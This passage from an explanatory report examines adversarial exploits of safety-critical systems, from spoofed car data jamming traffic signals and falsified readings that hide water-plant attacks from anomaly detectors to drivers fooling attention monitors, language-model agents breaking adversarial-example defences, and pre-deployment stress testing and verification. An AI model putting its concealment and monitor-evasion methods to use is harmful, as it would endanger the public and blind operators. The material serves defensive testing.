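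I-SIG must compute its signal plan within the shortest permitted green light, usually 5 to 7 seconds, so its developers limited how far ahead it plans. Within that limit, it selects the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. A single car reported as arriving late can therefore determine the plan for every car. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

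Faster computers could remove that weakness, but the researchers found another. Until about 95% of cars have the radio, which could take 25 to 30 years, I-SIG has to use the cars that report to estimate where the others are. False data from one car can distort that estimate. In a simulation of a real junction, based on an hour of filmed traffic, this made left-turn queues spill over and block whole approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

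A system can have this kind of weakness without using machine learning. I-SIG was vulnerable because it relied on reports it could not check and because its developers had taken a shortcut to save computing time. The driving software that stopped for cardboard boxes also followed hand-written rules. Learning probably matters more for diagnosis and repair. Chen and colleagues could trace a fault in I-SIG to a particular design choice, but researchers have not settled why KataGo misjudges loops. A conventional system may still be expensive to fix. For I-SIG, Chen and colleagues recommend better algorithms, faster roadside computers and checking cars' messages against sensors that the road authority controls.

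### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The clearest use of permitted inputs was a performance that the German artist Simon Weckert publicised in 2020, in which he pulled 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, this turned the street from green to red on Google Maps, which could lead the app to reroute drivers. 9to5Google reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The phones sent no false messages, since they really were moving slowly down the street, but Google Maps wrongly treated them as cars in a jam.

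The trick was less reliable than it looks in the pictures. The cart had to keep moving, and Weckert often had to pull it up and down the same street before a jam appeared. Android Authority reported that a single vehicle passing at normal speed made the map show normal traffic again. If 99 phones move at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h, the average speed is only about 5.5 km/h, so Google was probably not relying on a plain average. It is unclear whether a learned model or a simpler rule produced the false jam.

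The false jam therefore appeared only on an otherwise empty street, where there were few drivers to delay. A person could still use the method to keep traffic off a road, but they would have to keep pulling the cart for as long as they wanted the effect to last.

### Hiding an attack on a water plant

In water treatment, researchers have mostly attacked learned anomaly detectors, which watch the plant's sensors and warn operators when the readings look wrong. Much of this work uses data from SWaT, a small plant in Singapore. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes SWaT as producing five gallons of drinking water a minute. The plant's operators ran it for eleven days and staged 36 attacks during the last four. All 36 involved intercepting and changing data on the plant's network, which requires the attacker to already have access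 to it.

Such an attacker can do harm without fooling any learned model. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) gives the example of a false low reading from a water tank, which could start a pump and make the tank overflow. Fooling the anomaly detector only hides the attack. In *ConAML* (2020), the attacker takes over the flow sensors and calculates false readings that are still physically consistent with each other. These readings could get past detectors from earlier research.

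*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) tested concealment live on another water testbed, WADI. The researchers manipulated its equipment in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes. The detector flagged most of the manipulations when the researchers did not hide them, but none when they also falsified the sensor readings it received. Before the attacks, it had raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. At that rate, operators would get about seven false alarms a day and might start to ignore real ones.

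Concealing an attack gives the attacker more time. If the liquid in a tank is a metre below the rim and rising a centimetre a minute, an alarm after five minutes leaves operators 95 minutes to react. If falsified readings prevent the alarm, a safeguard that doesn't depend on those readings has to stop the pump.

### What relays and interlocks still prevent

Engineers usually guard against the most dangerous failures with devices that don't need a learned model. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and disconnects the line if the current is too high. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, a float switch wired directly to a pump can cut the pump's power when a tank is full. If these devices have their own sensors and wiring, false data on the plant's network can't disable them.

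| Attack | Does it require a break-in? | What hard-wired protection can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting grid lines | Yes, or physical sabotage | Damage from overloaded lines | Blackouts |
| Falsifying grid measurements | Yes | Damage from overloaded lines | Bad decisions, and possibly blackouts |
| Altering a forecast's weather data | Usually, though perhaps not at the power company | Damage to equipment | Higher costs and occasional loss of supply |
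| Sending false car data to a signal | Yes, but only into a car's radio, which the attacker may own | Green lights that are too short or too long | Congestion |
| Pulling phones in a handcart | No | Nothing | A misleading map |
| Hiding an attack on a water plant | Yes | Overflows and burst pipes | Harmful changes that stay within the limits |

I-SIG's hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times regardless of the planning software's output. The single-car attack stayed within those limits and still caused a jam. Similarly, an interlock in a water plant stops a pump at a fixed level but may not detect that water has been slightly undertreated for weeks.

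Protection on a power grid can even help an attacker cause a blackout. The simulator in the 2026 competition disconnects a line if an overload lasts too long, or immediately if it is severe, much as relays do on a real grid. This protects the line but shifts its power onto the others, which may then disconnect as well. A resulting blackout resembles a robotaxi's forced stop, except that it can leave hospitals and water pumps without mains power.

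## Who would attempt it, and at what cost

Few people have both a reason to exploit a safety-critical machine and the means to do it. Anyone can walk up to a robotaxi, but most people who have interfered with one wanted to annoy the company or make a point. Someone who wants to black out a city would probably damage a substation or break into a control room, because both are more direct than looking for a flaw in a learned model.

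Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability s and brings a gain G, while the chance of getting caught is p, the penalty is F and preparation costs C. Its expected value is

sG − pF − C

A rational adversary would use it only if this is above zero and higher than the same sum for the simplest alternative. The table compares six kinds of adversary on this basis and gives rough judgements of the risk.

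| Possible adversary | Gain | Risk of getting caught | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Publicity, and fewer machines in service | High, but some accept it | Marching, blocking a depot or damaging vehicles |
| Pranksters | Amusement or a popular video | Moderate, because cameras record them | Almost any other prank |
| Fraudsters | Insurance payouts, stolen cargo or false billing | Moderate, and higher with repetition | False paperwork, or a staged crash with a human driver |
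| Users seeking convenience | Less effort, or more control over the device | Low until something goes wrong | Often none |
| Robbers | Passengers' money and belongings | High, because cameras record them | Robbing pedestrians |
| Hostile states | Military advantage or disruption | Others may identify them but can rarely punish them | Hacking, jamming or sabotage |

The cone incidents show that protesters and pranksters will use an exploit if it is free and easy. They are likely to stick to forcing cars to stop, because they don't need to injure anyone and a protest group that injured someone would probably lose public support. A robber could also force a car to stop, but would be on camera, and passengers probably carry little more than pedestrians do.

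Insurance fraud gives a stronger motive to cause a collision, but a driverless car is a poor target for it. In an invented example, a staged crash earns the fraudster $20,000 if the fraud goes undetected and costs them $30,000 if it is exposed. If a robotaxi's recordings expose the fraud 80% of the time, the fraudster loses $20,000 on average. If the other car has a human driver and no camera, and the chance of exposure is 20%, the fraudster gains $10,000 on average. A fraudster who found a reliable way to make robotaxis crash would also have to use it sparingly, because the company could compare the recordings.

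### Drivers who fool the attention monitor

A machine's own user may be its most likely adversary. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control speed but need a person to watch the road, so they monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Some drivers deliberately defeat these monitors so they can do something else. They can practise in their own cars for as long as they like, usually with nobody watching, so the sceptics' arguments about rehearsal and exposure hardly apply to them.

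NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated how well Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers engaged. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The investigators also counted 49 injuries, but only in the 143 frontal crashes they analysed in detail, so the total is probably higher.

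Many of the drivers had time to react. Investigators had enough data on 109 of those 143 crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. One crash seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, but NHTSA concluded that they weren't engaged enough in driving. A monitor can only measure signs of attention, and these signs evidently didn't reliably show that someone was watching the road.

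In its closing summary, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role. Misuse includes losing concentration, and the published figures don't show how many drivers set out to fool the monitor, so the crashes can't be treated as a count of exploits. They still show how dangerous it is to satisfy the monitor without watching the road, which is the aim of anyone who defeats it on purpose.

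In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its vehicles with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA later opened a query into the remedy after further crashes and preliminary tests of the updated cars raised concerns.

Patients who tell an insulin pump about meals they haven't eaten mostly risk their own health, whereas an inattentive driver also endangers other people.

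### Two traders and a predictable program

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money by learning how a trading program run by the US broker Timber Hill would respond to their trades. Nobody's safety was at stake, and it's unclear from the reports whether the program used machine learning, but the traders used only ordinary purchases and sales of shares, which were permitted inputs.

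According to TradeWinds, a shipping news service, the program didn't distinguish between large and small trades. The traders could therefore push up its price for a rarely traded share by buying smaller and smaller amounts, then sell at a profit. They made about $50,000 this way.

A trading program that ignores the size of trades can be exploited. Suppose it raises its price by 1 krone after every purchase, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner, then makes four purchases of 10 shares each, at 101, 102, 103 and 104. The trader has spent 104,100 kroner on 1,040 shares, and the price is 105. Selling all of them in one trade brings in 109,200 kroner, a profit of 5,100 before fees and any gap between buying and selling prices. The four small purchases caused most of the price rise, though they totaled only 40 shares. They would barely have moved the price if the program had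 raised it in proportion to the number of shares bought.

Information Age reports that Larsen and Veiby worked out the program's behaviour independently. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen said. They needed far less trial and error than the Go experiment, which took a million training games, partly because the weakness was simpler. Each attempt also cost them little, since they could make small trades and learn from the program's response.

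The legal risk was considerable, though. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports that police arrested the men, who faced up to six years in prison. In 2010, a court convicted them of market manipulation, fined them both, and gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90. They won on appeal, and prosecutors took the case to Norway's Supreme Court, which cleared them in 2012 by three votes to two.

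Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* says the majority found that the men had acted in full transparency. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* says two expert witnesses had testified that such trading was common market practice. It adds that Norwegian traders had come to see the pair as Robin Hood figures.

The ruling makes it easier to argue that exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour is not necessarily wrongdoing. It gives much less guidance on cases involving roads or hospitals, where a court would also have to consider the danger to other people. Even in this financial case, the judges were almost evenly divided, and the traders spent years under threat of punishment for a modest profit. Someone who exploits a robotaxi can't assume that the act is legally safe just because it involves no hacking.

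### What states and thieves do to satellite navigation

Attacks on satellite navigation show what adversaries with more money and equipment choose to do. In *From Hormuz to the cockpit*, Kassas (2026), an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, explains the two main methods. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false signals, so that a receiver reports the wrong position or time. Both methods require a transmitter and attack a sensor, so neither uses permitted inputs. They also work on receivers that contain no learned model.

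States already interfere with satellite navigation on a large scale. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Some ships' systems showed them at airports or a nuclear power plant. Armed forces were mainly trying to throw drones and missiles off course, and the ships were not their targets.

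Hunt (2026) reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the interference also affects about 900 flights a day. It can set off warnings telling pilots at a safe altitude to pull up. Pilots can also navigate by radar, ground-based transmitters or instruments that track the aircraft's own movement, so the rest of the system often catches the error. However, the president of an international pilots' federation fears that repeated false alarms will make pilots trust genuine ones less, so this protection may weaken as incidents accumulate.

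Kassas links the interference to ship groundings and collisions. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, opens its *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) with the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025. The physical consequences of attacking navigation are therefore much less hypothetical than those of altering road signs.

A state can use one transmitter to affect every receiver within range, whatever software they run, whereas a sticker pattern works only where a camera can see it and may fool only some models. Identification also seems to be a weak deterrent for states. After interference affected Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026, RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) pointed to a Russian ship as the likely source, but a navy is much harder to punish than an individual.

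Criminals also use spoofing. Kassas describes thieves who used it to steal two truckloads of tequila worth $1 million, and smugglers and illegal fishing fleets that falsify ships' positions. These cases weaken the argument that criminals will always choose crude methods. They will use a technical attack if it is reliable and profitable enough. In these cases, though, they attacked the location signal directly rather than an AI system.

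Spoofing could also support an attack on a driverless car. In the screen attack on driving models, for example, it might keep the car from noticing that it had missed its turning. But the attacker would need more equipment and would have to keep the false route consistent with the maps and the car's measurements of its own movement.

### Whether records would reveal an injury

The street incidents with robotaxis involved adversaries but no reported injuries, and investigators didn't attribute the Autopilot crashes that injured and killed people to an outside adversary. Neither group of cases can establish whether an adversarial input has ever hurt anyone, because nobody collected them for that purpose. Apruzzese and colleagues' search of more than 1,600 AI failures doesn't settle the question either, because it looked for kinds of attack and dates from 2022.

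Even a thorough search that found no injuries would be hard to interpret. Suppose each injury has an independent chance r of entering a database with a description that identifies the adversary's role. The chance that N injuries leave no identifiable record is

(1 − r)ᴺ

If investigators have a 50% chance of recognising an exploit as the cause of any one injury, the chance that they miss all 20 is about one in a million, but it rises to about 36% if they have a 5% chance of recognising each one. The strength of an argument from the absence of records therefore depends on how likely investigators are to recognise an exploit.

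NHTSA's Autopilot investigation had no category for crashes caused by an adversarial object or manoeuvre. Investigators placed 165 crashes under "other vehicle fault" and 131 under "indeterminate", together nearly a third of the total, and excluded both groups from their main analysis. If another driver had deliberately provoked a Tesla into crashing, investigators might have put the crash under "other vehicle fault". If someone had used a printed pattern to hide an obstacle from the car's cameras, they might have recorded only that the car hit something an attentive driver would have seen.

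Manufacturers may never learn of some crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla largely received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The car also needed a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Robotaxi companies may have better recordings, but outsiders usually depend on the companies to say what happened.

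Finding the cause can take time even when several independent systems record the event. In January 2026, seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach reported GPS outages but reached port safely. Aircraft and ground stations recorded problems in the same hour. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that harbour officials' minutes from six days later listed a GPS test as the likely cause. An altered road sign that someone removes after a crash would leave far less evidence.

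These gaps don't suggest that many such injuries have happened. Repeated crashes at one place, or a method that spread by video, would probably attract attention. A few isolated cases could more easily go unrecognised, so the lack of records is better evidence against a widespread problem than against a rare one.

### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper to find

An exploit could become worthwhile for more people if AI reduces the preparation cost, C. The effect depends on what kind of attack AI helps with. Software intrusion relies on mistakes in code that let an outsider take control. Finding behavioural exploits, which use only permitted inputs, is a different skill.

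AI has become very good at some intrusion tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic staff wrote the paper about their own company's model, and it concerns software security, so it doesn't show that the model could find a manoeuvre that confuses a car. If AI makes intrusion easier, behavioural exploits might even become less attractive to attackers who are willing to break in.

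*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that falls somewhere between the two skills, tests whether language models can defeat published defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simpler ones written as teaching exercises. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and has to make small changes to the images so that the defended model misreads them. An attack counts as successful if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its original level.

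The first three rows below show individual models. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added Opus 4 and the combined result.

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

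Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.51 per defence attacked, or roughly $4 per defence broken at its 13% success rate on real code. Many of the failures came from difficulties with the code before the attack had properly begun. Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and calculated usable gradients for 22, of which it broke 11. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

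Models that are better at programming might therefore score much higher on the benchmark without any new insight into adversarial examples. The published scores are too old to show whether this has happened. The conference results stop at Opus 4, and the project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Sonnet 3.7. Even a perfect score would be far from showing that a model could carry out a real-world attack, because the benchmark's attacker has the source code and can edit individual pixels.

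Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, come closer to measuring skill at behavioural exploits. They gave language models no access to the victim's code. The victims were 75 game-playing programs, and a model had to reconstruct each one by watching it play and, if it wished, by writing opponents to test its reactions. The researchers then measured how far the reconstruction's moves differed from the victim's in the same situations. If D₀ is that difference for a simple starter program and D is the smallest difference a model achieved, its score is

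1 − D/D₀

GPT-5 scored 72% on average, and the weakest model scored 34%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 51% for about six cents a run. Stronger victims were not noticeably harder to reconstruct, although all of them were among the better players in the collection.

The reconstructions also helped with attacks. In a separate tournament, five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the victims, and all five won more often with a reconstruction than with only the rules of the game. The weaker models benefited most, because the stronger ones often found a winning strategy by playing.

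Those victims were short, fixed programs, much easier to describe than a neural network. The score also covers only situations that arose in play, so a reconstruction that copied KataGo's ordinary moves could score very well and still miss its weakness involving loops, which rarely arise in ordinary games. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare situations may matter disproportionately. Their results show that AI can cheaply learn a simple program's behavior, which would have helped with Timber Hill's program, but not that it can find hidden flaws in a learned controller.

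In driving, language models have not clearly made the search for collisions more efficient. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used one small language model to design manoeuvres for two adversarial cars and another to advise the first when progress stalled. About 91% of the simulated scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a conventional search program. But the conventional program found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 against 136, although its results varied more between runs.

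The victim in the main tests was the simulator's built-in autopilot, and the adversaries didn't have to drive lawfully or avoid damaging their own cars. By the researchers' rough test, the victim had room or time to avoid about 60% of the collisions, and many of the rest may have been little different from ramming.

Song and colleagues' earlier search for manoeuvres took only minutes per attack, so making it faster would save an attacker little time. Getting an accurate copy of the target system to practise on is a bigger obstacle, and a language model can't supply a company's private driving software. Developers have that software and can use similar tools to improve it. In *PlannerForge* (2026), language-model agents adjusted the settings of a program that plans a car's path, and its collision rate in tests fell from 19.0% to 8.4%.

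## Tests that could reveal a weakness before deployment

Developers can look for exploits under better conditions than almost any attacker can. They have the real software, can run it in a simulator as often as they like, and lose nothing when an attempt fails. The available test methods find different faults, so a system that passes one test may fail another.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing the methods, because researchers have tried several of them on it and the other aircraft is a natural opponent. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X. Its engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, had a computer work out the best advice for each situation, and stored the answers in a very large table. This makes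 ACAS X strictly an optimised controller rather than a learned one, but researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Most tests count a near mid-air collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Deciding what the adversary may do

Testers need to define a threat model and a list of permitted inputs before they run a test. For collision avoidance, one tester might assume a hostile pilot who ignores all advice, can fly any manoeuvre the aircraft can perform, and knows which system the victim carries but can't alter it. Another might assume two competent pilots who follow the advice after a few seconds' delay, and look only for collisions that happen by chance. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a system that passes the second test may well fail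 the first.

The tester also has to decide which failures count. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that no collision-avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. A test that counts every collision would therefore fail every system. Tests of driverless cars need to record forced stops as a separate kind of failure, because if only collisions counted, a car that never moves would get a perfect score.

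Listing the inputs that the tests may use requires little more than experts' time, but the later tests will miss anything left off the list. If the list for a self-driving car covers only other vehicles, pedestrians and road signs, for example, the tests will not reveal what happens when someone puts a cone on the bonnet, however much computing they use.

### Training an adversary against the frozen system

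The method used to attack Go programs carries over almost unchanged to collision avoidance. The adversary would fly the other aircraft against a frozen copy of the system and receive a higher reward the closer it got to the system's aircraft. In their talk, Wang and colleagues recommended this kind of adversarial optimisation for validating safety-critical systems.

The result of an adversarial search means little unless the developer also reports how much compute the search used. A developer who had patched KataGo against the pass attack, and then searched for other attacks with only 1% of KataGo's training compute, might have found nothing and declared the program safe, because finding the cyclic attack took several times as much. A graph of the adversary's success rate against compute would show whether the rate was still rising when the search ended.

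A training run can also miss an exploit by chance, because it can settle on a poor strategy and never leave it. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a particular exploit, a single run misses it 70% of the time, but ten independent runs all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Several short runs may therefore be more informative than one long run, unless the exploit only appears late in training.

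Training an adversary against the driving system in simulation is the method most likely to find something like the cyclic attack on Go programs, which no tester would have thought to include in a list of test cases. However, the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. The adversary may exploit an error in the simulated physics that doesn't exist on a road, or miss a weakness that the simulator leaves out. The search could also take more computing time than it did in Go, because a realistic driving simulator runs much more slowly than a board game.

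Another difficulty is that an unrestricted adversary can win easily by ramming the victim. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the victim's lane at the last moment. ACERO avoided this by requiring the adversary to drive lawfully and escape undamaged. Lee and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary for finding failures that are likely to happen.

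### Adaptive stress testing

Their method, which they describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, lets an adversary control the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the pilots' decisions. A statistical model gives the probability of each disturbance. At the end of a run, the adversary's total reward is

B + Σ log p(disturbance), if the system failed

−d + Σ log p(disturbance), if it did not

where B is a fixed bonus for causing a failure and d measures how far the run was from one, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the adversary gets the highest score for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

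The table shows three invented flights of four steps each, with a bonus of 100 and the distance counted in hundreds of feet.

| Flight | Probability of each step | Sum of logs | Ending | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two violent manoeuvres | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001, 0.001 | −14.0 | Near collision, +100 | 86.0 |
| Four slightly unusual turns | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −9.2 | Near collision, +100 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary flying | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.4 | Passed 3,000 feet apart, −30 | −30.4 |

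The second flight scores highest because it is about 120 times as likely as the first and also ends in a near collision. But the bonus has to be large enough. If it were zero and the aircraft in the harmless flight passed only 500 feet apart, the adversary would score −5.4 for that flight and −9.2 for the failure, so it would learn to avoid failures.

Lee and colleagues, who were on the team validating ACAS X, used the method on prototypes of the system. The FAA supplied the software in compiled form, so they couldn't see its internal state. They got around this by letting the adversary choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the team could replay any failure exactly.

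The adversary decided how the pilots flew until the system gave an instruction. The pilots followed its first vertical instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the adversary looked for the worst outcome, so these figures are not collision rates. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on a laptop, found no near collisions.

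Most failures had several causes. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot's aircraft was now the lower of the two, so it climbed towards the other. The researchers considered many such cases too rare to justify a change, since earlier warnings would also produce more false alarms.

One of the three-aircraft failures was more clearly a design fault. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, which suggests the method finds faults that matter to engineers.

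Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for failures that occurred in one but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and in a second search 39 did so under TCAS but not under ACAS X. ACAS X, the newer system, was safer on average, reducing the probability of a near collision by 17% in one set of 75 million ordinary simulated encounters. It still failed in some situations that TCAS handled, partly because it gives warnings later.

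This comparison could also help test driverless cars, with a model of a competent human driver as the second system. The adversary would get no credit for ramming the car or blocking the road, because the human driver would fail too. The remaining failures would be those that make a driverless car easier to exploit than one driven by a person. The method would need a good model of human driving, which is hard to build.

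Adaptive stress testing can miss deliberate attacks because its log-probability term heavily penalises inputs that are unlikely to occur by chance, such as a pattern printed to fool a camera. A tester could replace that term with an estimate of the money each action would require or the risk that it would expose the attacker, but nobody has data for such estimates comparable to the radar records behind the aircraft model.

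Engineers have also used the method outside aviation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems whose internal workings the tester can't see. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, recommends it for finding rare dangerous conditions and notes that NASA centres are exploring related adversarial methods.

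### Searching for a broken safety rule

Falsification starts from a precise safety rule and searches for a run that breaks it. The rule has to yield a number that shows how close each run came. For two aircraft that are h feet apart horizontally and v feet apart vertically, one such number is

score = the lowest value during the flight of max(h/500 − 1, v/100 − 1)

The score falls below zero only if both distances are too small at the same moment. Suppose that in one flight the aircraft are 750 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at their closest, which gives a score of 0.5. In another, they are 550 and 20 feet apart, which gives a score of 0.1. The search program would keep the second flight, alter it slightly and try again. If the altered flight brings them to 450 and 80 feet, the score is −0.1 and the program has found a near collision.

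Fuzzing works similarly, by repeatedly altering inputs and keeping the promising ones. Both methods ignore probability, so they suit an adversary better than adaptive stress testing does, but they may return failures that no one could stage. ACERO and PlanFuzz are examples from driving. PlanFuzz found forced stops because it included a rule for when a car should keep going.

The result is only as good as the rule. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025), a team from Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, translated American safety standards and driving rules into formal logic, with help from language models. Their report, *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, gives this example:

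always (a pedestrian is on the crossing → eventually the car has stopped before the crossing)

The word "eventually" in the rule sets no deadline, so a car could drive through the crossing while someone was on it, stop there on its next trip, and still satisfy the rule. Celik and colleagues offer the rule only as an illustration, and a time limit would fix it. But a search program that looks for violations of a rule would never report a failure that the rule allows.

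A search program may also keep returning versions of the same failure. To avoid this, Celik and colleagues tried generative flow networks, which produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. If three manoeuvres earn rewards of 10, 8 and 2, the program should produce them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, while a program that only maximises reward would settle on the first. Their improved version did better than existing versions on standard problems involving a grid, a mathematical function and a simulated robot arm. They connected their tools to openpilot and Autoware, but the published comparison covers neither, so it is unclear how many more driving faults the method would find.

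Running complete driving software is also slow. Celik and colleagues could not get Autoware to run faster than real time in their simulator. At that speed, 100,000 one-minute drives would take about 69 days on one machine.

Engineers can't reliably save time by testing driving software only on the hardest cases. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), passing a critical test doesn't generally mean that an automated driving system will pass less critical ones. For example, a car might brake for a vehicle that pulls out 20 metres ahead but try to pass one that pulls out 30 metres ahead, and hit it. Engineers can often infer that a bridge is safe under lighter loads from a test at its heaviest load, but driving software changes its plan with the situation.

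### Estimating ordinary risk faster

Accelerated statistical testing estimates how often a system will fail in normal use without waiting for millions of uneventful miles. The simulator presents dangerous situations much more often than they really occur, and the tester corrects for this with importance sampling. If a situation has probability P in ordinary traffic and probability Q in the test, each failure in it counts as P/Q of a failure.

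Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles, but the simulator puts one into every tenth simulated mile. Each crash then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 simulated miles contain 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is

20 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000002 crashes per mile

or one crash in five million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 100 million miles to produce the same 20 crashes, so the test is 10,000 times faster.

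The weighting that makes this estimate accurate also makes it unsuitable for measuring adversarial risk. It gives the cut-in little weight because ordinary drivers rarely cause one, but an attacker can cause one on every attempt. In the example, the attacker would succeed in 2% of attempts. A developer who reports only the final rate hides that figure. The test has already measured it, so the developer could also publish the failure rate for each type of situation without further testing.

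Accelerated testing is still useful for deciding whether a car is safe enough for normal traffic, and for checking that a repair hasn't made ordinary driving worse. But it can't test how the car handles anything the traffic model leaves out, such as a printed pattern or a crowd of people with cones.

### Proving that a failure can't happen

The methods described so far can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification is meant to prove mathematically that no input in a chosen range causes a failure.

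Researchers had a practical reason to try formal verification on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft computers, and 45 small neural networks could replace it using less than 3 megabytes. But the networks only approximate the table, and testing them at a finite number of points can't rule out a wrong answer in between.

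Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed the program *Reluplex* to close this gap. Each of the 45 networks has 300 simple units that output zero if their input is negative ("off") and pass it on unchanged otherwise ("on"). If the on units are known, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. However, 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex tries to find an input that breaks the rule being tested before fixing every unit's state, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when it gets stuck. For each rule tested, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 69 or less across the networks.

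| Rule that the networks should obey | Networks that obeyed it | Networks that broke it | Not settled | Computing time for the settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| The same, second version | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and slow, score "clear of conflict" well | 41 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 days |
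| In a similar situation, never rate "clear of conflict" worst | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, never advise a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| If they are far apart vertically after a weak left turn, advise only the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

The 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The single violation in the last row was a real fault that simulations had also shown. Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

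They also proved that no adversarial example existed within a certain distance of particular inputs, which is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. For three of the five inputs they tried, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the numbers fed to the network could alter its advice. For the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05.

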